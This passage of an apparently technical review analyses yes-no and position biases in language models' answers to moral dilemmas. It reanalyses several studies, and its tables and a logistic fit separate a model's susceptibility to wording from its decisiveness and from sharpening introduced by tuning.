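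In English, all five models answered "no" to "Is this clause valid?" more often than they chose "void" when offered "valid" or "void". Four of them also seemed to say "no" more often when asked whether they disagreed that the clause was valid. Braun concluded that the models favour the word "no", whether it means agreement or disagreement. There was no clear pattern in German or Polish.

The "disagree" comparison uses the wrong baseline, though. Answering "no" there means the clause is valid, but Braun compares the number of "no" answers with the number of "void" answers to the neutral question. All five models answered "no" less often than they answered "valid" to the neutral question.

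One can also check for a lean without using the neutral question. A model that treats "agree" and "disagree" as opposites should answer "no" to one of the two questions about each text, or 50% of the time overall. These are the shares of "no" answers calculated from Braun's English counts:

| | Do you agree? | Do you disagree? | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33% | 41% | 37% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 58% | 22% | 40% |
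| Gemma 2 27B | 25% | 47% | 36% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62% | 8% | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 43% | 51% |

Four of the five models lean towards "yes" and GPT-4o is about even, so Braun's results are poor evidence for a general lean towards "no". They fit better with a tendency to reject the statement in the question, since every rewording made the models reject it more often than the neutral question did. The neutral question always listed the option matching that statement first, so some of the increase may come from losing a preference for the first option.

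Braun tested no base models. Bhatt and Ivanova (2025), in *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models*, compared eight pairs of base and instruction-tuned models on simple factual questions, half with "yes" as the right answer. Their bias score is the share of "yes" answers minus the share of "no" answers. They report that instruction tuning reduced the bias by 0.04 to 0.17 on average, depending on the questions and the prompt. The size and direction of the bias varied by model family.

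This doesn't contradict Study 4, because a model that learns to answer factual questions correctly loses its bias on a balanced set. Dilemmas have no right answers that would bring a model back to 50%. Bhatt and Ivanova also don't specify whether they averaged the sizes of the biases or their signed values. If they used signed values, a shift towards "no" would look like a reduction in bias. Either way, they took the more probable word as each model's answer, so strict sharpening could not have changed the score.

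### Word, position and verdict

An answer of "yes" uses a particular word, picks the option printed in a particular place, and affirms whatever the question asks. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated these three factors in 1.35 million trials on 20 moral dilemmas. The study tested ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models in 23 configurations, which differed in how much reasoning they requested.

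Each dilemma has a cost–benefit course, which does harm or breaks a moral rule for the greater good, and an alternative that follows the rule. Huang asked whether the model approved of a course or opposed it, and put either "yes" or "no" first. The yes–no bias is the probability that the model endorses the cost–benefit course when doing so requires answering "yes", minus the probability when it requires answering "no".

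Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning turned off had the largest bias, −0.91 with "yes" printed first. This means it endorsed the cost–benefit course 91 percentage points less often when doing so required answering "yes" rather than "no". With "no" printed first, the bias was −0.49. The average of the two, −0.70, is the effect of the word. The model also favoured the option printed last, which strengthened the bias by 0.21 when "yes" came first and weakened it by the same amount when "no" came first.

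Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with the letters A and B, and varied which letter stood for which verdict, to test whether a model was avoiding the word "yes" or avoiding affirmative verdicts. Sonnet 4.5's bias toward the affirmative verdict was +0.04, indistinguishable from zero. The model favored the word "no" (a word effect of −0.70) and the last option listed, but showed no general tendency to reject what it was asked about. Huang decoded fewer complete sets of answers from this model than planned, but the word effect is large enough that this probably doesn't matter much.

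GPT-5.6-Luna shows the reverse. With no reasoning, its ordinary yes–no bias was −0.08, and the effect of the word was −0.03. With letters as labels, its bias toward the affirmative verdict was +0.42 (95% interval 0.27 to 0.58), the largest on the panel. This bias also appeared with other labels, at every level of reasoning. Answering "yes" is also affirmative, so if the effects add up, Luna must also have a bias of about the same size against the word "yes". The two biases would then cancel out in a test like Cheung and colleagues'.

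Reasoning changed these effects without any further training. It moved Sonnet 4.5's overall bias towards zero by 0.70. Luna's overall bias barely changed, but its tendency to favour the affirmative verdict fell from 0.42 to 0.22. A base model that answers immediately and a tuned model that reasons first could therefore have different biases even if tuning had changed nothing else.

### Susceptibility and decisiveness

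A wording can affect two models equally and still produce different measured biases, because one model was closer to undecided. Huang separates the wording's effect from the model's stance by measuring the stance, θ, without yes–no questions. The model rates how acceptable each course of action is on numerical scales, in 24 forms. θ is the average rating of the cost–benefit course minus that of the alternative, and ranges from −1 to 1.

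The model for the answers is

p₊ = σ((θ + m)/s) and p₋ = σ((θ − m)/s),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns log-odds into a probability. Here p₊ is the probability of endorsing the cost–benefit course when that takes a "yes", and p₋ is the probability when it takes a "no". The bias is p₊ − p₋. The number m is the model's susceptibility to framing, meaning how far the wording moves the point at which it changes sides. The number s is the width of the transition. If s is small, the answer jumps from almost never to almost always as the stance crosses that point, and Huang calls such a model decisive.

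The log-odds of the two answers are (θ + m)/s and (θ − m)/s. Sharpening multiplies both by γ, which is equivalent to dividing s by γ and leaves m unchanged. A reward worth δ for saying "yes" adds δ to the log-odds of p₊ and subtracts it from those of p₋. This changes m to m + δs and leaves s unchanged. With s = 0.2, for example, a δ of 0.61 raises m by 0.12.

The table shows how sharpening changes the bias when m is 0.05. The middle columns are for a stance of 0.1, and the last column is for a dilemma on which the model is closer to undecided.

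| s | γ | p₊ | p₋ | Bias at θ = 0.1 | Bias at θ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1 | 68% | 56% | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 95% | 73% | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| 0.02 | 10 | 99.9% | 92% | 0.08 | 0.79 |

At a stance of 0.1, where both wordings favour the cost–benefit course, sharpening first raises the measured bias and then lowers it towards 0, although the model's susceptibility never changes. At a stance of 0.02, the wordings favour opposite courses, so sharpening keeps raising the measured bias towards 1.

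The average bias of a heavily sharpened model therefore depends on how many dilemmas lie within m of an even split. The *OMIT* results fit this pattern. Lee and colleagues kept only scenarios on which a language model gave conflicting answers when role-playing different moral philosophies. The eight models answered "no" twice on about 30% of these scenarios, compared with about 12% of a sample of the excluded ones.

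A low bias score can therefore mean either that a model resists the wording or that it favors one option too strongly for the effect of the wording to show. Huang found both. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning had an m of −0.03 for the word, and it was close enough to even on 17 of the 18 dilemmas in the main analysis for a larger effect to show. But it had an attachment of +0.22 to the affirmative verdict, so it resisted only the words. Gemini 3 Flash was near even on only three dilemmas, and the fit attributed its low score to the effects of word and position cancelling out.

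The panel included no base model, so nobody has yet used the fit to test for sharpening on this question. Comparing the pretrained and chat versions of Llama 3.1 would be a natural way to do it. If tuning sharpened the answers, s should fall and m should stay the same. If it taught the model to prefer "no", m should shift toward "no".

A fall in s would not by itself prove sharpening, however. Huang sampled every model at temperature 1 and still found values of s from 0.03 to 0.95. In an open model, s halved when the model reasoned before answering. Anything that makes a model's verdicts follow its ratings more closely will lower s, and tuning might do that by helping the model understand the question better.

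Sharpening could also change the ratings. Suppose a base model rates a course 8 out of 10 with probability 60% and 4 otherwise, for an average of 6.4. Sharpening with γ = 2.5 raises the average to 6.9. Since m is measured in the same units as the stance, it could appear to change too. Using the base model's stances in both fits would avoid this, provided the base model can use the rating scales. The estimates would also be rough for a strongly biased model. For Sonnet 4.5, Huang trusts the sign of m but not its size.

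In its present form, the test would provide little evidence about omission bias, because Huang's stance runs from the moral rule to the cost–benefit course, and either one can involve acting. A learned preference for inaction would probably raise θ on some dilemmas and lower it on others, and could leave both m and s unchanged. Detecting it would require comparing the two models' ratings to see whether the chat version's had moved towards whichever course involves doing nothing.
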